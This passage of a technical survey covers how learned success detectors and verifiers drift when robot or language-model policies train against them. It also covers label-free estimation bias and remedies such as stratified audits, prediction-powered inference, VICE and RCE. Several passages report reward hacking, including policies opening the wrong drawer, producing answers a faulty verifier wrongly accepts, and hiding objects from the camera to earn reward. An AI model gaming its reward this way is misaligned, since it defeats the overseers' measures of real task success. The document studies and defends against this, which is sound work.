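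The longest run lasted 500 updates, and its detector had learned from 10,000 episodes. Over the first 300 to 350 updates, the policy's success rate on held-out scenes rose from about 0.55 to 0.70. The detector's recall stayed near 0.98 and its precision stayed between about 0.85 and 0.90, while its FPR rose from about 0.08 to 0.30. Under label shift alone, the FPR would have stayed at 0.08 and precision would have been 0.97 at 70% success. Reweighting by the verdict predicts the roughly constant precision and rising FPR.

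The match is loose, however. A success rate of 0.55, a recall of 0.98 and an FPR of 0.08 imply a precision of 0.94, above the reported range. The success rate comes from held-out scenes and the error rates from training episodes, which may have had a lower success rate at the start. If the figures describe the same episodes, the FPR rose more than the formula predicts. Reweighting with a k of about 2.1 would raise the success rate from 0.55 to 0.70 but the FPR only to 0.15.

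After about 300 updates, the true success rate stopped improving and then declined. Precision fell, the FPR stayed high, and the share of episodes the detector accepted levelled off. Reweighting by a yes/no verdict can't explain the decline in success rate, because it favours successes over failures whenever J is positive. The policy must have changed in a way the formula leaves out, for example by learning failures that its initial version rarely or never produced. The optimiser may also have become unstable once nearly all the rewards were the same.

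A second run, which stopped after 200 updates, improved throughout. The detector's FPR grew to about 0.35, and its precision stayed above about 0.85. Stopping early avoided the decline, but the detector's acceptance rate could not show when to stop, since it rose during the improvement and then stayed high. Zhang and colleagues could see the turning point only because the simulator provided true outcomes.

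In a third run, the detector missed more successes, with a recall of 0.7 to 0.8, an FPR of 0.1 to 0.2 and a precision of about 0.8. The policy's success rate stayed around 0.5 for 200 updates. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a useful detector needs high recall and reasonably stable precision, and that a very low FPR is neither necessary nor sufficient. Three runs are weak evidence for this. The low-recall detector had a J of about 0.60, compared with 0.90 at the start of the long run, so its learning signal was weaker from the beginning. It had also learned from one checkpoint's episodes, while the other two detectors had learned from episodes of two checkpoints with different success rates. But the detector in the second run ended with a J of about 0.63 while its policy was still improving, so J doesn't fully explain the difference.

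### Failures that rise together with success

The drawer experiments of Luo and colleagues show which failures increase when a visual reward model supplies the reward. An episode is a success if the robot opens the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. It is a wrong-object failure if the robot doesn't do this and instead opens the partly open upper drawer by more than 20 mm. These labels come from the simulator's state, which the reward models never receive.

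They trained the same initial policy against different rewards. Each training run had 40 iterations of 126 episodes, and they tested the trained policies on 512 fixed starting conditions. They also ran some of the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for the initial policy and 120 for each reward. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in each outcome.

| Reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
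|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1 | 25.7 | not tested | not tested |

With Robometer as the reward, success rose by 10.2 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Over five runs each, wrong-drawer failures rose 9.2 ± 3.8 points more with Robometer than with the completion signal. After three more runs of each, the difference was 8.3 ± 3.3 points. On the real robot, the difference was 14.2 points, with an interval of about ±10 points. RoboReward-8B, another general-purpose reward model, had the same effect, so the problem isn't specific to Robometer.

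Wrong-drawer failures made up 17% of all failures before training against Robometer and 34% after it. In drawer episodes from a related experiment, Robometer's success test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. At that acceptance rate for wrong-drawer failures, and if the test accepted no other failures, its false positive rate would have risen from 0.15 to 0.31. These estimates are only illustrative because the acceptance rates come from other policies.

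Two common checks didn't detect the problem. Task success rose during training, and on the initial policy's episodes Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.850. But its AUROC for successes against wrong-drawer failures was only 0.539, little better than chance. The overall AUROC was high because at least three quarters of the failures were of other kinds, mostly episodes where little happened, and Robometer scored those low.

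The reweighting formula predicts that under weak training (large β), an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the episodes it competes with. On the drawer task, it competes with all episodes. Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so both outcomes should have increased, and both did. Wrong-drawer failures don't need to outscore successes to become more common. With a yes/no reward, a kind of failure becomes more common if the detector accepts it more often than it accepts episodes overall.

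Stronger training eventually lowers the success rate if wrong-object failures have the highest scores, because the policy moves from successes to those failures. In the experiments with a frozen policy and a trained selector, this happened in both drawer runs that used Robometer and GRPO.

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that they could run before training:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation conditions.
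2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every episode with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the episodes they compete with.

The check was right in all nine studies that fine-tuned the full policy, and seven of the nine predictions were made before training. The most demanding test used three arrangements of the cubes in the stacking task. The check flagged one arrangement, where training against Robometer raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% of episodes. In the other two, wrong-cube stacks disappeared. Across 26 settings in the selector experiments, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89.

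The check needs labels for only 120 to 512 episodes, while one training run has 5,040. But someone has to anticipate the relevant kind of failure, and the initial sample will not include kinds that appear only during training. The engineer also needs to know which outcomes replace each other. On the stacking task, the initial policy chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack replaced a correct one, and Luo and colleagues compared those two outcomes instead of using the overall average.

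Their repair doesn't need labels. After each episode, they copied the simulator's state, returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its initial position, rendered the frames again and scored them with Robometer. A robot then got no credit for opening the wrong drawer. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, close to the results for the true completion signal. On the real robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for Robometer alone, and succeeded about as often. In the flagged stacking arrangement, success rose from 19% to 82%, and no wrong-cube stacks remained.

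Luo and colleagues also re-rendered the final state without moving anything. Wrong-object failures still increased, so resetting the objects caused the improvement. Giving zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved didn't work on the drawer task, because successful episodes also nudge the other drawers. Training more gently only slowed the increase. The repair requires a simulator that can reset objects, and it removes only the reward for moving the wrong ones. For example, a carrot leaning on the rim of the right plate would look the same after re-rendering.

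### Language-model verifiers

A verifier's FPR can rise even if nobody trains against it, because a better policy makes mistakes that are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and then judge the answers without a reference solution. Each verifier saw eight answers per question from each model, four correct and four incorrect where possible. As the answering model became stronger, the verifiers accepted correct answers slightly more often but rejected far fewer incorrect ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a fall in the true negative rate from 0.68 to 0.17 in this study, so the FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83. If the TPR were 0.90 in both cases, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07.

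A strong model's wrong answers come more often from hard questions, but this does not seem to explain the result, because Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relation between a question's difficulty and the share of wrong answers that verifiers rejected. Difficulty mainly affected the TPR. According to Gupta and Joshi, verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A policy that starts to solve hard problems could therefore lower a verifier's pooled TPR, which works against the rise that reweighting predicts.

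These were 15 different models, not one policy at 15 stages of training, and none had trained against the verifier. Gupta and Joshi point out that no one has directly measured how often this effect increases a policy's false positives in reinforcement learning. In a related case they report, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrongly credited grew from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge of medical answers, but showed no such trend with a strong judge.

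In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added known errors to a perfect verifier for arithmetic problems and trained policies against it. Because they knew the true answers, they could measure the FPR at every step. Random errors kept the FPR constant by construction and mostly delayed learning. Errors that depended on the response let the policy learn to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepted. In one setting, the FPR rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and learning stalled because almost every response received the same reward. In others, the true success rate collapsed.

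The initial FPR didn't predict the outcome, and a very low one could still lead to collapse. The reweighting formula applies to each prompt separately, so a low overall FPR doesn't guarantee high precision, or a high cap on the success rate, on every prompt. On a prompt that the policy never answers correctly, every accepted response is a false positive, however rare. A policy that learns to produce such responses on hard prompts can start producing them on easy prompts too, which would explain a collapse. Wrongly rejected correct answers did less harm in these experiments, because the policy could usually learn to express the answer in a form that the verifier accepted.

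Errors that depend on the response don't always become more common during training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on 250 Python tasks, with rewards based on either each task's original tests, about three on average, or a much larger set of about 105 tests. The original tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, so these errors were as repeatable as the ones in the derivation above. Over 400 training steps, the share of false positives didn't grow in two of three model families and declined in the third. There was also no growth in a continuation to 800 steps. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but models trained with them were only 0.20 points less accurate on other problems than models trained with the larger set.

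The untrained models already produced the same wrong programs, so Zhang concludes that the tests selected existing mistakes and the policy learned no new ones. Reweighting is also a form of selection, but under it rewarded mistakes should become more common. Their frequency might have stayed flat here because GRPO compares responses to the same task. If the tests accept nearly all of a model's answers to a task, right or wrong, the rewards in the group are nearly equal and provide little training signal. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, so the result may not hold for stronger policies or longer training.

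### The effect on the estimated success rate

BBSE takes the change in the acceptance rate and attributes all of it to the success rate. Let ΔTPR and ΔFPR be the changes in the two rates since the engineer measured them, and J the old value of TPR − FPR. The error in the estimate is

estimated s − true s = [(1 − s) × ΔFPR + s × ΔTPR] / J

Reweighting by the verdict raises both rates, so BBSE overestimates the success rate.

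At the best point of Zhang and colleagues' long run, the success rate is 0.70, the TPR is 0.98 and the FPR is 0.30, so the detector accepts 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.776 of the episodes. An engineer who still uses the old FPR of 0.08 estimates a success rate of (0.776 − 0.08)/0.90, or about 0.77. With 200 episodes, the standard error is about 3 points, so the 7-point error might be mistaken for sampling error. With 10,000 episodes, the standard error falls to 0.5 points but the bias stays at 7 points, so the engineer would be confident in a wrong estimate.

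The estimated improvement is also wrong. A constant error in the FPR mostly cancels when the engineer compares two checkpoints, but the error from a changing FPR doesn't. Here the policy's success rate rose from 0.55 to 0.70, a gain of 15 points, whereas BBSE would estimate a gain of about 22 points. The bias is largest relative to the true success rate early in training. If the running example's FPR rose from 0.05 to 0.10 while the true success rate was 2%, BBSE would estimate 7.4%.

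The verdicts can't reveal the error, because they provide one number, the acceptance rate, and the engineer needs to know three: the success rate, the TPR and the FPR. If the detector accepts 77.6% of episodes and its TPR is 0.98, all of these combinations fit equally well:

| Current FPR | True success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.70 | 0.27 |

In the running example, only very strong training pushes the acceptance rate outside the range possible under label shift. At k = 100, the detector accepts 97% of episodes, more than its old TPR of 0.95, and BBSE gives an impossible success rate of 1.02. At k = 10, BBSE gives a plausible 0.78, but the true rate is 0.62.

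For a policy trained on yes/no verdicts, the reweighting formula suggests a different estimate. Training changes how often the detector says yes but not the share of successes among accepted episodes, or the share among rejected ones. This is covariate shift, with the verdict in place of the full record. The estimate is therefore

s = q × (old precision) + (1 − q) × (old share of successes among rejected episodes)

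In the running example at k = 10, this gives 0.75 × 0.83 + 0.25 × 0.013, or 0.62, which is exactly right because the example satisfies the formula's assumptions. Label shift and reweighting give a range of 0.62 to 0.78 for the same verdicts, but the true value can fall outside such a range. For the robot figures above, taken at face value, the reweighting estimate is 0.73. The true value of 0.70 is below both estimates because the FPR rose more than reweighting predicts.

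### What the full scores can show

A detector's scores contain more information than its verdicts, and sometimes they show that label shift has failed. The earlier detector confidently accepts 80% of successes and 0.5% of failures, and doubtfully accepts another 15% of successes and 4.5% of failures. In this example, the policy starts at 20% success and trains on the yes/no verdict with k = 10. The table gives the share of episodes at each score level.

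| Score level | Before training | After training | Label shift with the same acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident yes | 16% | 53% | 62% |
| Doubtful yes | 7% | 21% | 13% |
| No | 77% | 25% | 25% |

Under label shift, the share of doubtful acceptances must be between 4.5% and 15% at any success rate, so a share of 21% is inconsistent with label shift. In a sample of 200 episodes, the engineer would expect about 25 doubtful acceptances and find about 43, a difference much larger than sampling error would explain.

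The engineer can conclude from this that something other than the success rate has changed, but not what the true success rate is. The extra doubtful episodes could be near misses or a new, clumsier way of succeeding. If nearly all the confident acceptances are still successes, the true success rate could be from 52%, if every doubtful episode failed, to 74%, if every one succeeded. The engineer needs information about the actual outcomes to narrow that range.

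Scores can fit label shift perfectly even when it doesn't hold. On the drawer task, Robometer gave almost the same scores to successes and wrong-drawer failures. Training against Robometer raised the combined share of these two outcomes from 31% to 52%. If their scores had been identical, a method that fits the scores under label shift would have assumed that wrong-drawer failures were still the same share of all failures. It would therefore have attributed the increase to successes and estimated a success rate of 43%, when the true rate was 27%. The fitted score distribution would have matched the observed one exactly, so a test for label shift would not have detected the violation.

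Using the detector's probability as the reward can hide the drift in the same way. If p is the probability and β is large, reweighting multiplies each episode's weight by about 1 + p/β, up to a constant, which is linear in p. Label shift also changes the frequency of calibrated scores by a factor linear in p, so the two can produce the same score distribution. For example, a calibrated detector's scores might be spread evenly from 0 to 1 for a policy with 50% success. If reweighting then moves the scores to the distribution that label shift would produce at 55% success, the true success rate has risen to only 51.7%. Maximum likelihood and BBSE would both estimate three times the real improvement, however many unlabelled episodes the engineer collected. The engineer can distinguish the two cases with expert labels on the policy's current episodes.

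## Using new expert labels to audit and retrain the detector

With a hundred expert labels on the policy's latest episodes, an engineer can estimate the current success rate, precision, TPR and FPR without the label shift assumption, even if training has changed what the failures look like. The engineer can also retrain the detector on new labels, but its scores then depend on the mix of successes and failures in the new training set, and several methods let that mix change as the policy improves.

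### The stratified audit

The engineer runs the detector on a batch of recent episodes, draws a random sample from the accepted ones and another from the rejected ones, and asks an expert to label both samples. The success rate is then

s = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

where p₁ is the share of successes among accepted episodes (the precision) and p₀ is the share among rejected episodes. The previous section used this formula with old values of p₁ and p₀. In an audit, the expert measures both on the current policy.

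At the best point of Zhang and colleagues' long robot run, the detector accepted 77.6% of episodes, and its error rates imply that p₁ was 0.884 and p₀ was 0.0625. So s = 0.776 × 0.884 + 0.224 × 0.0625 = 0.70, whereas BBSE with the old FPR gave 0.77. The same labels also give both error rates:

TPR = q × p₁ / s = 0.98

FPR = q × (1 − p₁) / (1 − s) = 0.30

With n₁ labels on accepted episodes and n₀ on rejected ones, the variance of the estimated success rate is

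q² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + (1 − q)² × p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀

Fifty labels in each group give a standard error of about 0.036, compared with 0.046 for 100 labels on randomly chosen episodes. The best split gives about 82 of the 100 labels to the accepted group, which is larger and has more mixed outcomes, and lowers the standard error to 0.030. Random labelling would need about 230 labels to match that. With this split, the audit's FPR has a standard error of about 0.065, which is small enough to distinguish 0.30 from the old value of 0.08.

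The audit is even more efficient when successes are rare. At 2% success, the running example's detector (TPR 0.95, FPR 0.05) accepts 6.8% of episodes. Labeling 50 accepted and 50 rejected episodes gives a standard error of 0.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for 100 random labels. The 0.6 figure is optimistic, because a sample of 50 rejected episodes would usually contain no successes, and zero out of 50 is compatible with a true share of up to about 6%, which would add more than 5 points to s. If the policy may have found a new way of succeeding that the detector rejects, the engineer should use more of the labels on rejected episodes.

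### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), whose tuned version is the PPI++ method mentioned earlier, combines a few expert labels with a model's predictions on many unlabelled cases. In the form given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate for a success detector is

s = λ × (average verdict on unlabelled episodes) + average of (outcome − λ × verdict) on labelled episodes

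The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the detector is biased. It is the average of the expert labels when λ = 0, and the acceptance rate plus the detector's average error when λ = 1. In the robot example, the detector misses successes in 1.4% of episodes and accepts failures in 9.0%, so its average error is 0.014 − 0.090 = −0.076. The estimate with λ = 1 is then 0.776 − 0.076, which is again 0.70.

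The best λ for a yes/no detector is p₁ − p₀, or 0.82 here. With this λ, 100 random labels and many unlabelled episodes give a standard error of 0.030, the same as the best split of the audit. That split is close to the groups' natural proportions here, so choosing episodes by verdict barely improves on tuned PPI. At 2% success it helps much more, because a random sample of 100 episodes would contain only about seven acceptances.

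*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) lists several extensions, of which stratified PPI is closest to the audit. Another, active statistical inference, sets each case's probability of being labelled based on the predictor's uncertainty. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* also has a stratified version, which divides cases into equal-sized groups by the judge's confidence and assigns more labels to the groups where the judge is less certain.

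Splitting the accepted episodes by confidence can considerably reduce the standard error. In the earlier example, where training on the verdict with k = 10 brought the true success rate to 62%, the confident acceptances are 98% successes and the doubtful ones 45%. Dividing 100 labels well between accepted and rejected episodes gives a standard error of 0.031. Treating confident and doubtful acceptances as separate groups lowers it to 0.022, with about half the labels going to the doubtful acceptances, although they are only 21% of episodes.

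The engineer doesn't know the best split in advance but can label in waves, using the first labels to decide where the next ones should go. The second wave then depends on the first, which complicates the error calculation. According to *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), one earlier adaptive design had no theoretical guarantees.

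*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that treating a model's predictions as real outcomes makes false discoveries more common, and it provides software to calculate how many expert labels a study needs. For a detector like the one in the robot run, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 65% to 70% requires about 600 audit labels at each checkpoint, or nearly 1,400 random ones. Small audits are therefore better at detecting drift in the FPR than small changes in the success rate.

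Some language-model developers recheck only the answers that an automatic checker rejects. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues took the reward from a fast rule-based checker and sent the answers it rejected to a small language model. If the checker's acceptances are all correct, its false negative rate is the number of rejections that the language model overturns, divided by the number of acceptances plus overturned rejections. They used an estimate of this rate to correct the reward. This method can't reveal false positives, and the language model's mistakes carry over into the correction.

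### When the policy's successes become negative examples

An engineer can also retrain the detector during reinforcement learning without any new labels. In VICE, the method that Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, introduced, the user supplies examples of the desired outcome instead of full demonstrations. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Train a classifier to separate the user's success examples from the policy's own recent experience.
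2. Train the policy to increase the reward that the classifier gives.

VICE uses every state the policy visits as a negative example. If the policy finds a failure that the classifier accepts, that failure soon becomes a negative example and its score falls. This counteracts the FPR drift described in the previous section, but VICE also labels the policy's successes as failures.

Suppose each batch has equal numbers of success examples and policy episodes, and the user's successes look like the policy's. A record that occurs only in successes then appears s times as a negative for every time it appears as a positive. The best possible classifier gives it a score of

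1 / (1 + s)

The table also gives the score for a near miss, an episode that a detector trained on equal numbers of labelled successes and failures would score at 0.70.

| Success rate s | Score of a clear success | Score of a near miss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

The order of the episodes stays the same, but the reward for turning a near miss into a success almost disappears. A fixed cut-off of 0.85, like PAKT's, would reject every success once s passed 0.18. VICE bases its reward on the log-odds instead of the score, but the difference between a near miss and a success still narrows from 3.1 to 0.1. If the algorithm draws negatives from a replay buffer, s in these formulas is the buffer's success rate, which lags behind the policy's.

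When the policy succeeds every time, the two sides of the batch have the same distribution, and the classifier can separate them only by details unrelated to the task. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) reports this in adversarial imitation learning, which trains a classifier in the same way on full demonstrations. In a simulated lifting task, the classifier still recognised the demonstrations it had trained on, but its scores for held-out demonstrations fell as the policy improved.

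### Weighting the classes by the success rate

The detector's scores stop drifting if the loss gives each success example a weight of s, the policy's success rate, and each policy episode a weight of 1. A clear success then has the same total weight among the success examples as among the policy episodes, so its odds are 1 at every success rate. For any other record, the odds equal the chance that the episode succeeded.

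*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) uses these weights to predict future success. Its method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), trains a classifier on state-action pairs. The positives are pairs that lead to success later, and the negatives are pairs from the replay buffer. If the positives are weighted by P(future success) and the negatives by 1, the best classifier's odds for a pair are the probability that the policy will succeed after taking that action in that state.

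The algorithm does not need to know P(future success), because this weight drops out of the calculation. Multiplying the distribution of pairs that lead to success by the probability of success gives the joint probability of the pair and the success, which the algorithm can estimate in two parts. The success examples provide the chance that the current state already solves the task, and the classifier's own prediction for the next step provides the chance of solving it later. Each update pushes the classifier towards 1 on success examples and, on buffer states, towards a value based on its next-step prediction.

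RCE's loss weights the success examples by 1 − γ, where γ is the usual discount on later rewards, and has no factor for the share of buffer states that solve the task. By the same algebra as above, the classifier's odds are therefore too high by a factor of one over that share. The policy can still learn without anyone knowing the share, because a factor common to all actions doesn't change which action has the highest score. But an engineer can't use the odds as probabilities for filtering or progress reports, and Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's predictions are poorly calibrated.

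Success examples alone can't show how likely a state is to solve the task, because a state's frequency among the examples also depends on how often the user visited it. RCE therefore needs an assumption about the user. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the user visited states as often as they occur in the robot's data, and point out that earlier methods, including VICE, make the same assumption without stating it. In their example, a person puts objects away on eye-level shelves, while the robot mostly works near the floor. If 80% of the examples show the high shelf and 20% the low one, and the robot's own data has the opposite proportions, the high shelf will seem 16 times as likely as the low one to solve the task. They also derive a worst-case version, which pushes the policy to reach many of the success examples and not only the easiest ones.

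In simulation, Eysenbach and colleagues compared RCE with VICE, Xu and Denil's method and several others on seven manipulation tasks, with 200 success examples per task. RCE did best on all seven and solved tasks such as hammering a nail, on which no other method made progress. They attribute the advantage to learning future success directly, without a separate reward function. The closest competitor also has no learned reward function, so the class weights may not be the reason for RCE's advantage.

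### Treating the policy's episodes as unlabelled

Xu and Denil kept the separate reward function but treated the policy's episodes as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, instead of labelling them all failures. This makes the task positive-unlabelled learning. If η is the share of successes in the mixture, the loss on real failures equals the loss from labelling the whole mixture as failures, minus η times the loss from labelling successes as failures, which is estimated from the success examples. With 1,000 buffer episodes and η = 0.40, the calculation first treats all 1,000 as failures, then removes the contribution of 400 typical successes and counts those 400 as successes.

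Unlike RCE, this method needs the buffer's success rate. If the engineer enters η and the true rate is s, the best classifier gives an episode a score of

(η / s) × (chance that the episode succeeded)

up to a maximum of 1. Too low an η makes every score too low, and too high an η does the reverse. With η fixed at 0.5, a clear success scores only 0.63 when the buffer's success rate is 80%. When the rate is 10%, an episode with a 20% chance of success already gets the maximum score.

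The estimated loss on failures can also become negative, which can lead a large neural network to overfit. Xu and Denil therefore use a loss that stops the estimate from falling below a small negative limit.

They write that η should rise as the policy improves and that a fixed value is not strictly correct, but they fixed it and left estimating it to future work. In the lifting task, the classifier labelled nearly everything a failure when η was low and nearly everything a success when η was high. Of the values they tried, 0.5 worked best. With η = 0.5, the share of the policy's states that the classifier labelled as successes rose towards one half. This doesn't confirm that half of those states were successes, because the loss pushes the classifier towards accepting a share η.

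In their imitation experiments, the method came close to expert performance on lifting. On cube stacking, it beat ordinary adversarial imitation by a wide margin but didn't reach the optimum. Each result is the average of five runs. They also used the same loss to train a second classifier to recognise states where a supervised reward model is reliable, and they set the reward to zero in all other states. Without this classifier, the stacking policy learned to earn reward by hiding all the objects from the camera.

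*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses the same loss with η fixed at 0.5. A constant η makes sense there because the unlabelled data is a fixed set, although the true value may not be 0.5. For a policy in training, a stratified audit of the buffer could provide an estimate of η, but the PU experiments above didn't try this.

### Asking the user about the best-scoring states

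Singh and colleagues had their robot ask for labels on its highest-scoring states because the usual rule of asking where the classifier is most uncertain had worked poorly. They wanted to remove false positives, not make the classifier accurate everywhere.

The real-robot experiment compared four methods. The naive classifier is trained once, before reinforcement learning starts. RAQ adds the user's answers to the training set and fine-tunes the classifier on it. VICE uses the policy's experience as negative examples, and VICE-RAQ does both. The table gives success rates over 10 trials.

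| Task | Labels requested | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Naive classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Shelving a book | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The two methods without queries received no labels beyond the 80 starting examples. With 10 trials, the difference between 60% and 100% could be chance, but the 0% results are clear failures. In simulation, VICE-RAQ also opened a cabinet door nearly every time in all five runs, while some runs of VICE and of RAQ failed.

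When a user labels a state a success, VICE-RAQ adds it to the positives but also leaves it in the replay buffer, where the algorithm can draw it as a negative. The queries therefore reduce the contamination of the negatives without removing it. The remaining contamination may have done little harm here because the runs were short, so much of each buffer came from the early, unsuccessful policy. At a buffer success rate of 20%, a clear success would still score 0.83.

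Labels for only the top-scoring states can't replace an audit, because the other states had no chance of selection and reweighting can't correct for that. An engineer with 100 labels could use half on randomly chosen accepted and rejected episodes to measure the detector, and half on top-scoring episodes to improve it.

### How recent robot systems retrain

Many recent systems train the success detector once and then freeze it, even though the policy keeps improving:

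| System | Labelled data | Share of successes the detector trains on |
|---|---|---|
| *HACTS* (2025) | 200 positive and about 1,000 negative data points | about 17%, if unweighted |
| *WoVR+* (2026) | single frames, from the first success onward | about 50%, by sampling each class in inverse proportion to its frequency |
| *Event2Reward* (2026) | 200 trajectories for each group of ten tasks | 86% in one group, 69.5% in the other three |

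In WoVR+, the reward also stays on once the classifier detects a success, so one false positive gives the policy reward for the rest of the episode.

Systems that retrain the detector during learning differ in when they retrain it. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) describes an "ever-correcting" reward classifier, which retrains whenever an operator corrects a false positive or a false negative. The paper's reason is that a classifier with up to 95% precision before training can still make many mistakes online, as the precision formula predicts if successes are rarer on the robot than in the test data.

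Retraining on corrections changes the training set's class balance. If an operator corrected all of the running example's mistakes in 1,000 episodes, a policy with 2% success would add 49 failures and 1 success to the training set, while a policy with 80% success would add 10 failures and 40 successes. The detector's scores would then shift with the policy's success rate. A near miss that scores 0.70 after balanced training would score 0.37 if the training set had 20% successes and 0.90 if it had 80%. With a cut-off of 0.85, the same near miss would start to earn reward only because the balance had changed.

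*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) alternates between adapting the reward model to new rollouts and training the policy. On real robots, the overall success rate rose by 20% to 26% over the starting policy and was 8% to 12% higher than with a fixed reward model, with the clearest gains in unfamiliar conditions. Both versions used the same amount of rollout data and policy training, so the advantage over the fixed one probably comes from updating the reward model. If the reward model is adapted on rollouts in the proportions in which they occur, the class balance of its training data changes every round.

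*ActProbe* (2026) retrains most often, training its detector from scratch at every policy update. The detector has only about 24,000 parameters and predicts failures so that the system can end hopeless rollouts early, while the simulator provides the reward. At each update, the system also resets the alarm threshold to the 95th percentile of the current successes' failure scores, plus a small margin, so at most about 5% of successes trigger an alarm. Because the threshold depends only on the successes' scores, not on how common successes are, it moves with the scores when a change in the training mix shifts them all in the same way.

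Some laboratories skip the detector. In several *USER* (2026) experiments, operators judged each attempt on a real robot, although a trained reward model gave comparable supervision on a peg insertion task. Other laboratories keep the old labels and reweight them, either by class or by how much more often the current policy would produce each episode.

An engineer can avoid the drift in scores by sampling successes and failures in the same proportions at each retraining. New labels then change only which successes and failures the detector trains on. The most useful new labels are usually the false positives, which become harder to find as precision rises. Finding 50 of them requires labeling about 70 accepted episodes when the running example's policy succeeds 2% of the time, but about 430 at the robot run's precision of 0.884.

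The retrained detector also has new error rates, which the engineer must again measure on held-out labels.
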